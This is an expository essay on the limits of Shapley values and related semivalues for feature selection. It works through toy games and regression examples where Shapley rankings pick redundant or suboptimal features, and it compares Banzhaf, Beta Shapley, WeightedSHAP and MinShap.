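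Ignoring coalitions that are too large for the budget can help, but not always. Fryer and colleagues expected that controlling coalition sizes, as Cohen and colleagues did in 2005, would help at least with the secret holder. In the five-feature example, it helps an analyst who keeps one or two features, since D and E come first at sizes 0 and 1. It fails if she keeps three. Averaging over sizes 0 to 2 gives A a score of 0.67 and D a score of 3, even though A, B and C are the best three features. A's average contribution at size 2 is only 2 because just one of the six pairs it could join is B and C. The average ranks A above D only if it includes models larger than the one the analyst will use.

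### The objection that most submodels are poor

The statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman object to averaging over submodels at all. Shapley meant his axioms for players in a cooperative game, and Verdinelli and Wasserman see no clear reason why axioms about a feature's importance should refer to every subset of the other features. They point out that most submodels predict badly, and question why anyone should care how a feature behaves in them.

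They prefer a version of removal loss, the increase in prediction error without the feature. Removal loss has a plain meaning, whereas they question what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. Their version divides this loss by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, the result is the square of the feature's coefficient.

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that its weights follow from symmetry and efficiency. If a score is a weighted average of marginal contributions, symmetry requires the same weight for coalitions of the same size, because otherwise a feature's score would depend on its name. Efficiency then requires the same total weight for every size, because the scores must add up to the payoff gained by growing the model from no features to all of them, one feature at a time.

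In the three-feature example, the average payoff is 0 with no features, 5 with one, 8 with two and 12 with three. It therefore grows in steps of 5, 3 and 4. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, treat these steps as a kind of Shapley value for the number of features, regardless of which features they are. The contributions of all the features at a given size add up to n times the corresponding step:

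| | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in average payoff | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of the three features' contributions | 15 | 9 | 12 |

If every size has a weight of 1/3, the scores add up to 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, the payoff of the full set. Any other weights would count one step more heavily than another. The total could still match the full set's payoff for some payoff functions, but efficiency requires a match for all of them, so the weights must be equal.

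This reply explains where the weights come from, but it answers the objection only for someone who wants to divide the full payoff. *Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) is mainly concerned with evaluating the prospects of individual players. It treats efficiency as a natural requirement for distributing wealth fairly, which is only one reason to value players. Feature selection does not distribute anything, so an analyst who wants the best ten of 100 features does not need all 100 scores to add up to the performance of the full model, which she will not use.

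The objection also partly applies to removal loss, which depends only on models with n − 1 and n features. An analyst choosing ten features from 100 has no more use for those models than for models with one feature. Removal loss is also zero for any feature that has an exact copy, as Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge.

### Semivalues and Beta Shapley

Without the efficiency axiom, the remaining axioms allow a family of rules that *Value Theory without Efficiency* (Neyman, Dubey and Weber, 1981) calls semivalues. A semivalue takes a feature's average contribution at each coalition size and combines these averages using any non-negative weights that sum to one. The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, as *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes. The Banzhaf value, the standalone payoff and the removal loss are also semivalues. If the payoff is additive, all semivalues assign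 a given feature the same score, because the feature contributes the same amount at every size.

*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) proposed setting the weights with two parameters, α and β. The method can be understood as letting each of the other features join a coalition independently with probability t, then measuring what feature i adds on average. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) uses this description to connect the various rules. If t is fixed at 1/2, all coalitions are equally likely and the average is the Banzhaf value. If t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the average is the Shapley value. Beta Shapley draws t from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes over that range.

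Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value. Raising α shifts weight towards small coalitions, and raising β shifts it towards large ones. In the three-feature example, the choice of weights can move feature 1 from last place to first:

| Semivalue | Weights of sizes 0, 1 and 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone payoff | 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
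| Beta(4,1) | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| Removal loss | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The Banzhaf values add up to 11.25 instead of 12, so they aren't efficient. Kwon and Zou consider this unimportant in machine learning because multiplying every Shapley value by the same constant also breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. A good ranking therefore doesn't need efficient scores, but whether unequal weights produce a better ranking depends on the data.

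Their evidence concerns training examples instead of features. An extra example makes little difference to a model that already has many, so its contribution to a large coalition is easily lost in noise. In one experiment, they gave wrong labels to a random 10% of 200 training examples. In small coalitions, the correctly labelled examples contributed clearly more than the mislabelled ones, but beyond about 150 examples the two groups were hard to tell apart. Weighting small coalitions more heavily is a sensible way to find labelling errors in this situation.

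Tian and colleagues point out that two examples can have equal Shapley values but different strengths, such as covering different parts of the data. When an analyst is choosing a subset of examples, one that covers the same part as an example already selected may add less than one that covers a new part. A score fixed in advance can't account for this, whichever coalition sizes it weights most heavily.

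The effect of changing the weights is easy to calculate for groups of synergistic features. If a group of g features has a dividend of a, the Shapley value gives each member a/g. The Banzhaf value gives each member a/2^(g−1), because a random coalition contains all the other members with probability 1/2^(g−1). In the earlier example, ten features are worth 100 together but nothing when any is missing, and nine others add 9 each. The Shapley value gives each of the ten a score of 10, while the Banzhaf value gives each only about 0.2.

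| Features to keep | Payoff of top Shapley values | Payoff of top Banzhaf values | Best possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 10 | 100 | 81 | 100 |

Selecting features by Banzhaf value gives the right set of nine but the wrong set of ten, and selecting by Shapley value does the reverse. In the five-feature example, all five features have a Banzhaf value of 3, so it can't be used to choose among them. The Banzhaf value works better for the feature that is useful only alongside at least two of the 99 others, giving that feature about twice the score of an ordinary one. Which semivalue selects well depends on how the features combine and how many the analyst will keep.

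### WeightedSHAP

Kwon and Zou followed Beta Shapley with *WeightedSHAP* (2022), which applies the same idea to features. Its payoff is based on a single prediction instead of a model's performance. A coalition's value is the expected prediction when only its features are known, minus the average prediction. To evaluate a ranking, Kwon and Zou revealed features in order, from the largest absolute score to the smallest. At each step they recorded the gap between the full prediction and the expected prediction given the features revealed so far. The sum of these gaps is the prediction-recovery error, and a lower error is better.

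The main simulation had 100 Gaussian features, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. The outcome depended directly on only 20 of them, plus noise. A linear model was trained on 10,000 examples, and three scores were compared on 100 new ones. The simulation also measured how accurately each score could be estimated from sampled coalitions.

| | Prediction-recovery error | Estimation error |
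|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Last contribution (size 99) | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The last contribution is the counterpart of removal loss for a single prediction. It ranked features somewhat better than the Shapley value did, but was the hardest of the three to estimate. Averaging over all sizes made the Shapley value the easiest to estimate but, in Kwon and Zou's view, diluted the most informative contributions. Large coalitions were more useful here, in contrast to their findings for training examples.

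WeightedSHAP's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the method chooses its weights using the same error it is judged on. For each prediction, it tries 13 sets of weights, including the Shapley weights, and keeps the set with the lowest prediction-recovery error. It therefore cannot do worse than the Shapley value, as Kwon and Zou note. Testing on new examples does not remove this advantage, because the method chooses the weights separately for each one. The last contribution is a fairer test of whether a different fixed weighting would help, and it reduced the error by only about 10%, compared with 53% for WeightedSHAP.

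Choosing the weights this way is legitimate if the aim is to summarize a known prediction with as few features as possible, but it gives little indication of which weights to use for a new task. Kwon and Zou did report gains on measures that the method does not directly optimize. On data about aerofoil noise, for instance, WeightedSHAP reached a squared error of 0.53 with ten features, while the error with the Shapley ranking never fell that low. Kwon and Zou had tripled the number of features in each real dataset by adding artificial ones correlated with the originals, so only five of the 15 features in the aerofoil data were genuine.

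*FW-Shapley* (2025) uses the same family of weights and aims to estimate the scores quickly. It warns that large parameters are a poor choice in practice because they concentrate nearly all the weight on a few coalition sizes. With ten features, Beta(16,1) already puts 64% of the weight on the standalone payoff.

### A comparison with retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested several weightings in December 2026 with model performance as the payoff, retraining a model for each coalition they evaluated. They used a dataset on the strength of cement mixtures, with 15 features, and one on personal income, with 11. On each, they trained LightGBM, which combines decision trees, and TabM, a neural network. They judged a ranking by removing features from the top down, retraining after each removal and adding up the drops in performance. Each drop counted 0.8 times as much as the one before, so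 a high total means that the features whose removal hurt performance most came early in the ranking.

Their own method is a semivalue that gives extra weight to the smallest and largest coalitions. These weights are a by-product of a sampling scheme designed to reduce the number of models that need training, and were not tuned to the test.

| Ranking | Cement, LightGBM | Cement, TabM | Income, LightGBM | Income, TabM |
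|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone payoff | 0.3521 | 0.3837 | 0.0609 | 0.0425 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5289 | 0.4934 | 0.0702 | 0.0531 |
| Shapley value | 0.5320 | 0.4912 | 0.0700 | 0.0543 |
| Extra weight on extreme sizes | 0.5319 | 0.4925 | 0.0732 | 0.0543 |
| Best of all methods tested | 0.5320 | 0.4987 | 0.0732 | 0.0573 |

The Banzhaf figures come from the least-squares prenucleolus. This rule and the Banzhaf value both rank features by the total payoff of the coalitions that include them, so they give identical rankings.

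The exact Shapley ranking was best in only one of the four cases, but never more than about 6% below the best. It beat the Banzhaf ranking twice and lost to it twice, by narrow margins. Ranking by standalone payoff did much worse, especially on the cement data. In these tests, taking some account of how features combine mattered far more than the exact weight given to each coalition size. Removing the top-ranked features first also starts from the full model, so it favours rankings that identify the features whose loss does the most damage. A ranking could do well at that without identifying the best three features to keep.

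## A feature in every best pair that ranks last

In both the glove game and Fryer and colleagues' secret-holder game, one player earns nothing alone and the other two are interchangeable. The secret holder ranks last, unlike the left glove, because the other two players can earn most of the payoff without it.

| Coalition | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Player 1 (the secret holder) alone | 0 |
| Player 2 alone, player 3 alone, or both together | 7 |
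| Player 1 with player 2, player 3 or both | 10 |

The secret is worth 3 to anyone who can already earn 7, and nothing otherwise. The Shapley values follow from the average contributions at each coalition size:

| | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 or 3 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Player 2 contributes 10 when it joins player 1 and 0 when it joins player 3, so its average contribution at size 1 is 5.

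Selecting the top two players by Shapley value keeps players 2 and 3, who together earn 7. Replacing either of them with player 1 would raise the payoff to 10. Removing player 2 or player 3 from the full set doesn't change the payoff, while removing player 1 lowers it by 3. The ranking does identify the best single player correctly, since players 2 and 3 earn the most alone.

An ordinary regression can produce these payoffs. Let the outcome be a signal with variance 10, and let features 2 and 3 be identical columns, each equal to the signal plus noise that is independent of the signal and has variance 30/7. Feature 1 is a suppressor equal to that noise. One noisy column explains a variance of 10² / (10 + 30/7) = 7, and the second copy adds nothing. Feature 1 explains nothing alone, but subtracting it from either noisy column recovers the signal, so the pair explains all 10.

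Zheng and Raskutti remark that a Shapley ranking cannot in general recover the best subset, which they define as the smallest one that performs as well as the full set. The secret-holder game is also difficult for their own approach. For practical reasons, they look for features with a positive removal loss, which make up the best subset if it is unique. This game has two best subsets, players 1 and 2 or players 1 and 3, and only player 1, who earns nothing alone, has a positive removal loss. Their MinShap score, the smallest of a player's marginal contributions, is zero for all three players. The score relies on the assumption that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Player 1 violates this assumption by adding nothing to the empty set but 3 to player 2.

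### Comparing two players directly

Subtracting one player's Shapley value from another's shows why player 2 outranks player 1. Take any coalition S that contains neither of them, and let w(s) be the Shapley weight of one coalition of size s. Player 2 can join S itself or S with player 1 already in it, so S accounts for two terms in player 2's value:

w(s) × [ v(S with 2) − v(S) ] + w(s+1) × [ v(S with 1 and 2) − v(S with 1) ]

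Player 1's value contains the same two terms with the players swapped. In the difference, v(S) and v(S with 1 and 2) cancel, which leaves v(S with 2) − v(S with 1), multiplied by w(s) + w(s+1). These two weights are s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! and (s + 1)! × (n − s − 2)! / n!, and their sum simplifies to s! × (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!. Adding up over every S gives:

φ(2) − φ(1) = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S with 2) − v(S with 1) ]

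Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, state this formula for training examples and use it to estimate the differences between Shapley values directly. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, give a version for every semivalue that leaves the sum of two neighbouring weights unsimplified.

There are C(n−2, s) coalitions of size s without either player, so each size has a total weight of 1/(n − 1). The gap between the two players' Shapley values is therefore a plain average over team sizes from 1 to n − 1. The term for each size is how much better a team does on average with player 2 instead of player 1.

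The secret-holder game has only two such comparisons. Player 2 earns 7 more than player 1 when each is alone, but 3 less when each is paired with player 3.

φ(2) − φ(1) = 7/2 − 3/2 = 2

A player that leads another by 7 when playing alone but trails by 3 in pairs still gets the higher Shapley value. An analyst choosing two players needs only the comparison in pairs, but the Shapley value averages it with the comparison of players alone, which matters only to someone choosing one.

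The payoff of players 1 and 2 together doesn't affect their order relative to each other, because it counts equally toward both their values. The payoff of the full set counts equally toward every player's value, so raising it from 10 to 100 would add 30 to each value and leave the ranking unchanged.

With three features, ranking by Shapley value is the same as ranking by standalone payoff plus removal loss. The sum is 0 + 3 for player 1 and 7 + 0 for each of the others. The best pair depends only on removal loss, since it leaves out the feature whose removal from the full set reduces the payoff least. Top-2 selection fails here because player 1's lower standalone payoff outweighs its higher removal loss, which puts it last in the Shapley ranking.

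Standalone payoffs don't always have this effect. *Different least square values, different rankings* (Laruelle and Merlin, 2002) gives an example in which a car dealer wants to promote the best of three salesmen. The table shows how many cars each man sells per day alone and how many sales the full team, which sells 10, loses without him.

| | Sales alone | Loss if missing | Sum | Shapley value |
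|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Robert | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Andrew | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Andrew sells the most cars alone but has the lowest Shapley value. Ranking him last is right for choosing two salesmen, because John and Robert sell 8.8 cars together and neither pair with Andrew sells more than 7.2. Andrew sells only 0.2 more cars than John when each works alone, while John sells 1.6 more than Andrew when each works with Robert.

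The failure in the secret-holder game does not depend on the numbers 7 and 3. If the interchangeable players earn *a* without the secret and *a* + *b* with it, each one's Shapley value exceeds the secret holder's by (*a* − *b*)/2. The secret holder therefore ranks last whenever the secret adds less than the others earn without it. In the glove game, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the left glove, which has the secret holder's role, ranks first.

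### Are the weights to blame?

Fryer and colleagues attribute the result to the weight of small coalitions, here the one-third weight on each player's standalone payoff. The Banzhaf value can test this explanation because it reduces that weight to a quarter. The values become 2.25 for player 1 and 4.25 for each of the others, so player 1 still ranks last and the gap is still 2.

The outcome of this test was guaranteed. Laruelle and Merlin note that with three players, the Banzhaf value matches the Shapley value after shifting every player's score by the same constant so that the scores add up to the value of the full set. Here the Banzhaf values add up to 10.75, and subtracting 0.25 from each gives 2, 4 and 4. *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices* (Saari and Sieberg, 1999) also reports that the two rankings always agree with three players but can be opposite with more.

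Other weights can change the order. If a0, a1 and a2 are the total weights of sizes 0, 1 and 2, player 2's lead is:

7 × a0 + 2 × a1 − 3 × a2

| Weights of sizes 0, 1 and 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (Shapley) | 2 | 4 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 (Banzhaf) | 2.25 | 4.25 |
| 1/15, 7/15, 7/15 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 (removal loss) | 3 | 0 |

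If sizes 1 and 2 have equal weight, player 1, the secret holder, ranks first only when the standalone payoff has a weight below 1/15, a fifth of its Shapley weight. The explanation is therefore right that standalone payoffs lower player 1's rank, but a moderate correction to the weights would not be enough to put player 1 first.

A general preference for extreme sizes isn't the problem either, because player 1 does better than player 2 only at size 2, which is the largest size and so also extreme. Even if standalone payoffs had no weight, size 2 would need more than two fifths of the weight to put player 1 ahead.

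The players' order can depend on the weights given to coalition sizes only because neither player contributes at least as much as the other at every size. Freixas (2009), in *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games*, proves that when payoffs never fall as players join, one player outranks another under every semivalue that gives all sizes some weight exactly when it contributes at least as much at every size and more at some size. Player 1 contributes 0, 3 and 3, and player 2 contributes 7, 5 and 0, so some weights rank player 1 higher and others rank player 2 higher.

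Limiting the size of the coalitions, as Cohen and colleagues did, would make matters worse in this game. A limit that excludes size 2 removes the only contributions that favour player 1, and the scores become 1.5 and 6. Their practice of recalculating after each choice can help. An analyst who first selects player 2 would then find that player 1 adds 3 and player 3 adds nothing, so she would choose the best pair. But if she starts with all three players and eliminates the lowest-ranked one, which is the direction that worked best in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, she discards the secret holder in the first round.

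The order also depends on how the analyst scores one-feature models. If player 1, the secret holder, earned x alone instead of 0 and every other payoff stayed the same, player 2's lead over player 1 would be (4 − x)/2. Player 1 would therefore rank first if x were above 4. An analyst might also consider one-feature models too crude to count and give all three single players a payoff of 0. Player 1's Shapley value would then be 4.33, and the other two players would have 2.83 each. Neither change affects the payoff of any pair, so the best pairs remain the same.

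This sensitivity also appears in real data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* ranked training examples in experiments and found that Shapley rankings were particularly unstable when the treatment of small coalitions changed. Banzhaf rankings, which depend much less on small coalitions, were more stable.

### Adding copies of player 2

Extra copies of player 2 change the ranking without adding any new ability. The highest payoff is still 10, and the secret holder still reaches it with any one copy.

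With four players, the secret holder adds nothing to the empty coalition and 3 to any coalition of size 1, 2 or 3, so its Shapley value is 9/4 = 2.25. Each copy adds 7 to the empty coalition. At size 1, it adds 10 if it joins the secret holder and nothing if it joins either of the other two copies, an average of 10/3. Larger coalitions always include another copy, so it adds nothing to them. Its Shapley value is (7 + 10/3)/4, or about 2.58. With five players, the secret holder's Shapley value is 2.4 and each copy's is 1.9.

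| Players, including the secret holder | Shapley value of secret holder | Shapley value of each copy | Payoff of top two by Shapley value | Banzhaf value of secret holder | Banzhaf value of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.58 | 7 | 2.63 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 10 | 2.81 | 1.06 |

The pairwise formula explains the change. A copy has a lead of 7 over the secret holder when each is alone. In teams of every larger size up to n − 1, replacing a copy with the secret holder raises the payoff by 3. A copy's overall lead is therefore:

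[ 7 − 3 × (n − 2) ] / (n − 1)

Each new copy adds one more team size at which the secret holder does better, while the comparison of single players still counts only once. The lead over the secret holder therefore falls from 2 with three players to 1/3 with four, and with five players the secret holder is ahead by 1/2.

Even selecting the top three of the four players fails, because it keeps the three copies, which earn 7, and leaves out the secret holder. The Shapley value ranks the secret holder last in this game, while the Banzhaf value ranks it first. Rules can disagree far more in larger games. Saari and Sieberg found that a single 15-player game can produce more than a trillion different rankings, depending on which index is used to measure the players' power.

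In the regression version, an analyst could correct the Shapley ranking by storing the noisy measurement in four columns instead of two. Deleting two of the four would bring the error back. Deleting three would leave only the suppressor and one noisy column, so top-2 selection would keep both. Duplicating the suppressor has the opposite effect. With two copies each of the suppressor and the noisy column, each suppressor has a Shapley value of 0.75 and each noisy column 4.25, so top-2 selection keeps the two identical noisy columns and explains only 7 of the 10.

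### The reversal in simulated data

Fryer and colleagues also looked for the reversal in 6,561 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, generated by varying two parameters, t1 and t2. The reversal appeared where t2 was slightly larger than t1 in absolute value. Their worked example uses t1 = 2 and t2 = 2.2, which puts t2 just outside the main simulation's range of −2 to 2.

They compared the Shapley values of performance with two related scores from a trained model: the average size of a feature's SHAP values, and SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss.

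| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of performance | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.97 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| SAGE | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Feature 1 ranks last on all three scores. But its Shapley value is only 0.02, or about 4%, below the highest, whereas the gap in the toy game was a factor of two. The SHAP and SAGE gaps are wider, at about 36% and 22% of the highest score.

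Small gaps between Shapley values can be hard to distinguish from noise. Wang and Jia trained a neural network on the same images five times, changing only the random seed, and the Shapley rankings of the images had an average correlation of 0.038 between runs. Feature rankings should be more stable, because a single image usually affects a model much less than a whole feature does. Even so, an analyst who found Shapley values of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in one dataset would have little reason to trust their order.

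The simulated data also differ from the toy game in that no feature is redundant. The full model has a payoff of 1.52 and no pair has more than 0.34, so removing any of the three features lowers the payoff by at least 1.18. In the toy game, either of the top-ranked players can be removed from the full set without lowering the payoff.

This structure helps to explain why the Shapley values are nearly equal, at roughly 0.5 each. A third of each feature's removal loss counts toward its Shapley value, and that third is at least 0.39 for every feature. The remaining 0.1 or so comes from models with one or two features.

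The simulation is therefore evidence that data can produce a reversal, but weak evidence that the reversal hurts performance much. An analyst limited to two features loses at least 1.18 whichever pair she keeps, and choosing the wrong pair adds at most 0.34 to that loss. The regression with a duplicated noisy column is a clearer example of harm, because top-2 selection there loses 3 of the 10 units of variance that another pair would explain.

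## Redundant features that outrank the ones they copy

In the regression version of the secret-holder game, the second noisy column adds nothing to a model that already has the first. A feature is redundant if it adds nothing once certain other features are present. A redundant feature can still have a high Shapley value, because that value is an average that includes what the feature adds to coalitions without those other features.

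### The taxicab game

Fryer and colleagues illustrate this with a taxi ride. Players 1 and 2 live on the way to player 3's home, so the fare depends only on who travels furthest. The fare is 10 if player 3 is in the taxi, 7 if player 2 is but player 3 is not, and 3 if player 1 rides alone.

The Shapley value divides this fare by stretches of road. All three players use the first stretch, which costs 3, so each is credited with 1. Players 2 and 3 share the next 4 equally, and player 3 alone accounts for the last 3. The values are therefore 1, 3 and 6. The contributions at each size give the same result:

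| | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Top-k selection works for every k here, because it always includes player 3, who earns the full 10 alone. But players 1 and 2 together receive 4 of the 10 even though they add nothing to the best set. A game in which the three players add fixed amounts of 1, 3 and 6 would have the same Shapley values, but there leaving out players 1 and 2 would reduce the payoff by 4. An analyst who keeps every player with a value above 2 would keep player 2 in both games, but player 2 would raise the payoff only in the additive one.

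Fryer and colleagues conclude that, in general, a feature's average performance across all submodels may be a poor indicator of its performance in the best ones. They suggest fixing the dominant feature in place before computing the other features' Shapley values. With player 3 fixed, players 1 and 2 would both score zero. They add that an analyst who can already identify the dominant features may not need to do any further selection.

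A chain of causes produces the same kind of game. In an example from Zheng and Raskutti, X1 has variance 1, X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and the outcome is X3 plus noise. Each noise term also has variance 1. Alone, X1, X2 and X3 explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, and any group explains as much as its last member in the chain. Their Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. X1 and X2 together receive more than a third of the explained variance, although neither adds anything once X3 is known.

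Fryer and colleagues' simulation of the taxicab is a weaker example. Its three features are independent, with means of 5, 10 and 20 and a variance of 1, and the outcome is the largest of them plus noise. The largest is almost always feature 3, so features 1 and 2 carry almost no information about the outcome. They still receive about 40% of the payoff, because the simulation measures improvement over a prediction of zero, and 5 and 10 are closer to 20 than zero is. Retraining the model for each subset and measuring improvement over the average outcome would reduce their shares to almost nothing.

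### Exact copies

Redundancy can also distort the ranking. Suppose two identical columns hold a measurement worth 12, and an independent third feature adds a fixed amount to any coalition. Each copy has a Shapley value of 6, and the third feature's value is the fixed amount it adds.

| Third feature adds | Top feature | Payoff | Best single payoff | Top two features | Payoff | Best pair's payoff |
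|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a copy | 12 | 12 | both copies | 12 | 17 |
| 8 | third feature | 8 | 12 | third feature and a copy | 20 | 20 |

If the third feature adds less than 6, selecting the top two features takes both copies, and the second is redundant. If it adds between 6 and 12, selecting only the top feature takes the third one. The duplicated measurement adds more, but its credit is split between two columns.

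Changing the weights on coalition sizes cannot solve this, because symmetry requires the two copies to have equal scores. The correct order is one copy, then the third feature, then the other copy, but equal scores put the copies next to each other unless all three features tie. Fryer and colleagues object to the symmetry axiom because it requires two strongly correlated features to get about the same credit, although a good selection may need only one of them. Recalculating the scores after each choice helps here, because the second copy's score falls to zero once the first is in the model.

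### A noisy sum that outranks its parts

A feature can be redundant without copying any single feature. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) gives two examples in which a redundant feature ranks first. In the first, the target T is the sum of three independent causes, A, B and C, plus some noise. A fourth feature, S, is the same sum plus separate noise. All the causes and noise terms have the same variance, and the payoff is R².

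T has four parts of equal variance, so each cause explains a quarter of it. S shares three of its four parts with T, which gives a correlation of 3/4 and an R² of 0.563. If the model already has A, adding S raises R² from 0.25 to 0.583, because subtracting A from S leaves a noisy measurement of B + C. If the model has both A and B, adding S raises R² from 0.5 to 0.625. Once it has all three causes, the only new information in S is its noise, which is unrelated to T.

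| | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.563 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.255 |
| A, B or C | 0.250 | 0.174 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.165 |

S has the highest Shapley value, but removing it does not reduce R². Removing any one of the lower-ranked causes reduces R² by 0.125. S also has no causal effect on T.

Ma and Tourani judge a selection by whether it is the smallest set of features that predicts the target as well as all of them. Here that set is the Markov boundary, the smallest set that, once known, leaves the other features with no further information about the target. In a causal diagram, it normally consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. T has no effects among the features, so its Markov boundary is its direct causes, A, B and C.

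An analyst who can afford only one or two features has a different problem, and there the Shapley ranking does well:

| Features to keep | Highest Shapley values | R² | Best choice | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0.563 | S | 0.563 |
| 2 | S and one cause | 0.583 | S and one cause | 0.583 |
| 3 | S and two causes | 0.625 | A, B and C | 0.750 |
| 4 | all four | 0.750 | all four | 0.750 |

The pairwise formula from the secret-holder game shows why S ranks above A. S leads A by 0.313 when each is alone and by 0.083 when each is paired with B, but trails by 0.125 when each is combined with both B and C. The average is a lead of 0.09, although only the comparison with both B and C matters to someone who wants three features.

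Ranking by removal loss would put S last, which is right for choosing three features but wrong for choosing one or two. No single ranking gives the best subset of every size, since the best pair includes S and the best three do not. Repeatedly eliminating the feature with the lowest Shapley value and recalculating doesn't solve the problem either, because the first round removes one of the causes, and R² can then never exceed 0.625.

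S ranks first even when it is a fairly noisy measurement, until its noise has about 2.2 times the variance of a single cause. Choosing S over the third cause would lower R² by almost nothing if S had almost no noise. The loss grows with the noise, to about 0.17 just before S drops below the causes. S's lead also grows with the number of causes. With ten instead of three, S would have more than seven times the Shapley value of any cause, and its removal loss would still be zero.

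### A stand-in for a synergistic pair

Ma and Tourani's second example combines redundancy with synergy. The binary target T depends on two binary features, A and B. The probability that T is 1 is 0.9 if A and B match, 0.05 if only B is 1, and 0.15 if only A is 1. A third feature, C, takes four equally likely values, one for each combination of A and B. A and B each differ from the value that C indicates for them 5% of the time, independently of each other.

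The baseline accuracy is 50%, because T is 1 half the time.

| Features in the model | Accuracy | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| C alone | 82.4% | 32.4 |
| A and B | 90% | 40 |
| C with A or B | 86% | 36 |
| All three | 90% | 40 |

(Ma and Tourani's text gives the accuracy of A or B alone as 0.0525. This is a misprint, since the probabilities they list give 0.525.)

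C adds 32.4 points alone, 33.5 when it joins either A or B, and nothing when both are present, so its Shapley value is about 22. A adds 2.5 points alone, 37.5 when it joins B, 3.6 when it joins C, and 4 when both are present. Its Shapley value is about 9, the same as B's. Top-2 selection therefore keeps C with A or B, which gives an accuracy of 86% instead of the 90% that A and B reach together. Removing C from the full model does not change its accuracy, while removing A or B lowers it by 4 points.

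Without C, A and B would each have a Shapley value of 20. Adding C cuts those values by more than half, without changing how well a model can perform using A and B together. C gets a large share because it improves performance on its own, whereas A and B do so only in combination.

Fryer and colleagues varied the 5% error rate and found that C wrongly ranks first when the rate is below roughly 20%. Calculating from the payoffs gives a threshold of about 18%. Top-2 selection loses 0.8 points of accuracy for each percentage point of error, so the loss reaches about 14 points just below that threshold. As with the noisy sum, a stand-in does the most damage when it is only just good enough to rank first, since a nearly perfect one does little harm and a very poor one ranks low. Fryer and colleagues also reran both examples with SHAP, which again ranked the redundant feature first, and SAGE, which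 ranked it last.

Their suggestion for the taxicab game, to fix the dominant feature before scoring the rest, would backfire in both examples. Fixing the dominant feature S would rule out the best three-feature model in the first example, and fixing C would rule out the best two-feature model in the second.

### MinShap: the smallest contribution instead of the average

Each of these redundant features adds nothing to at least one set of other features. S adds nothing when A, B and C are already included, and the stand-in adds nothing when A and B are. Zheng and Raskutti's MinShap scores each feature by its smallest contribution, so it gives all of these features zero, however much they add to other sets.

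| Example | Redundant features | Their MinShap score | Other features | Their MinShap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxicab | players 1 and 2 | 0 | player 3 | 3 |
| Noisy sum (R²) | S | 0 | A, B and C | 0.021 each |
| Stand-in (points of accuracy) | C | 0 | A and B | 2.5 each |

Keeping the features with positive MinShap scores gives the Markov boundary in both of Ma and Tourani's examples. Removal loss would select the same features with larger margins. In the noisy-sum example, A's removal loss is 0.125, six times its MinShap score, which is the small amount A adds to S alone. A feature's MinShap score is its smallest contribution, and its removal loss is one of those contributions, so the score can never exceed the removal loss. With exact payoffs, MinShap is therefore at least as strict as removal loss.

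The added strictness helps when the payoffs are estimates. An irrelevant feature may show a positive removal loss by chance, but it is less likely to appear useful in every coalition. MinShap samples random feature orders, retrains the model as it adds each feature, and keeps a feature only if its smallest estimated contribution exceeds a noise threshold.

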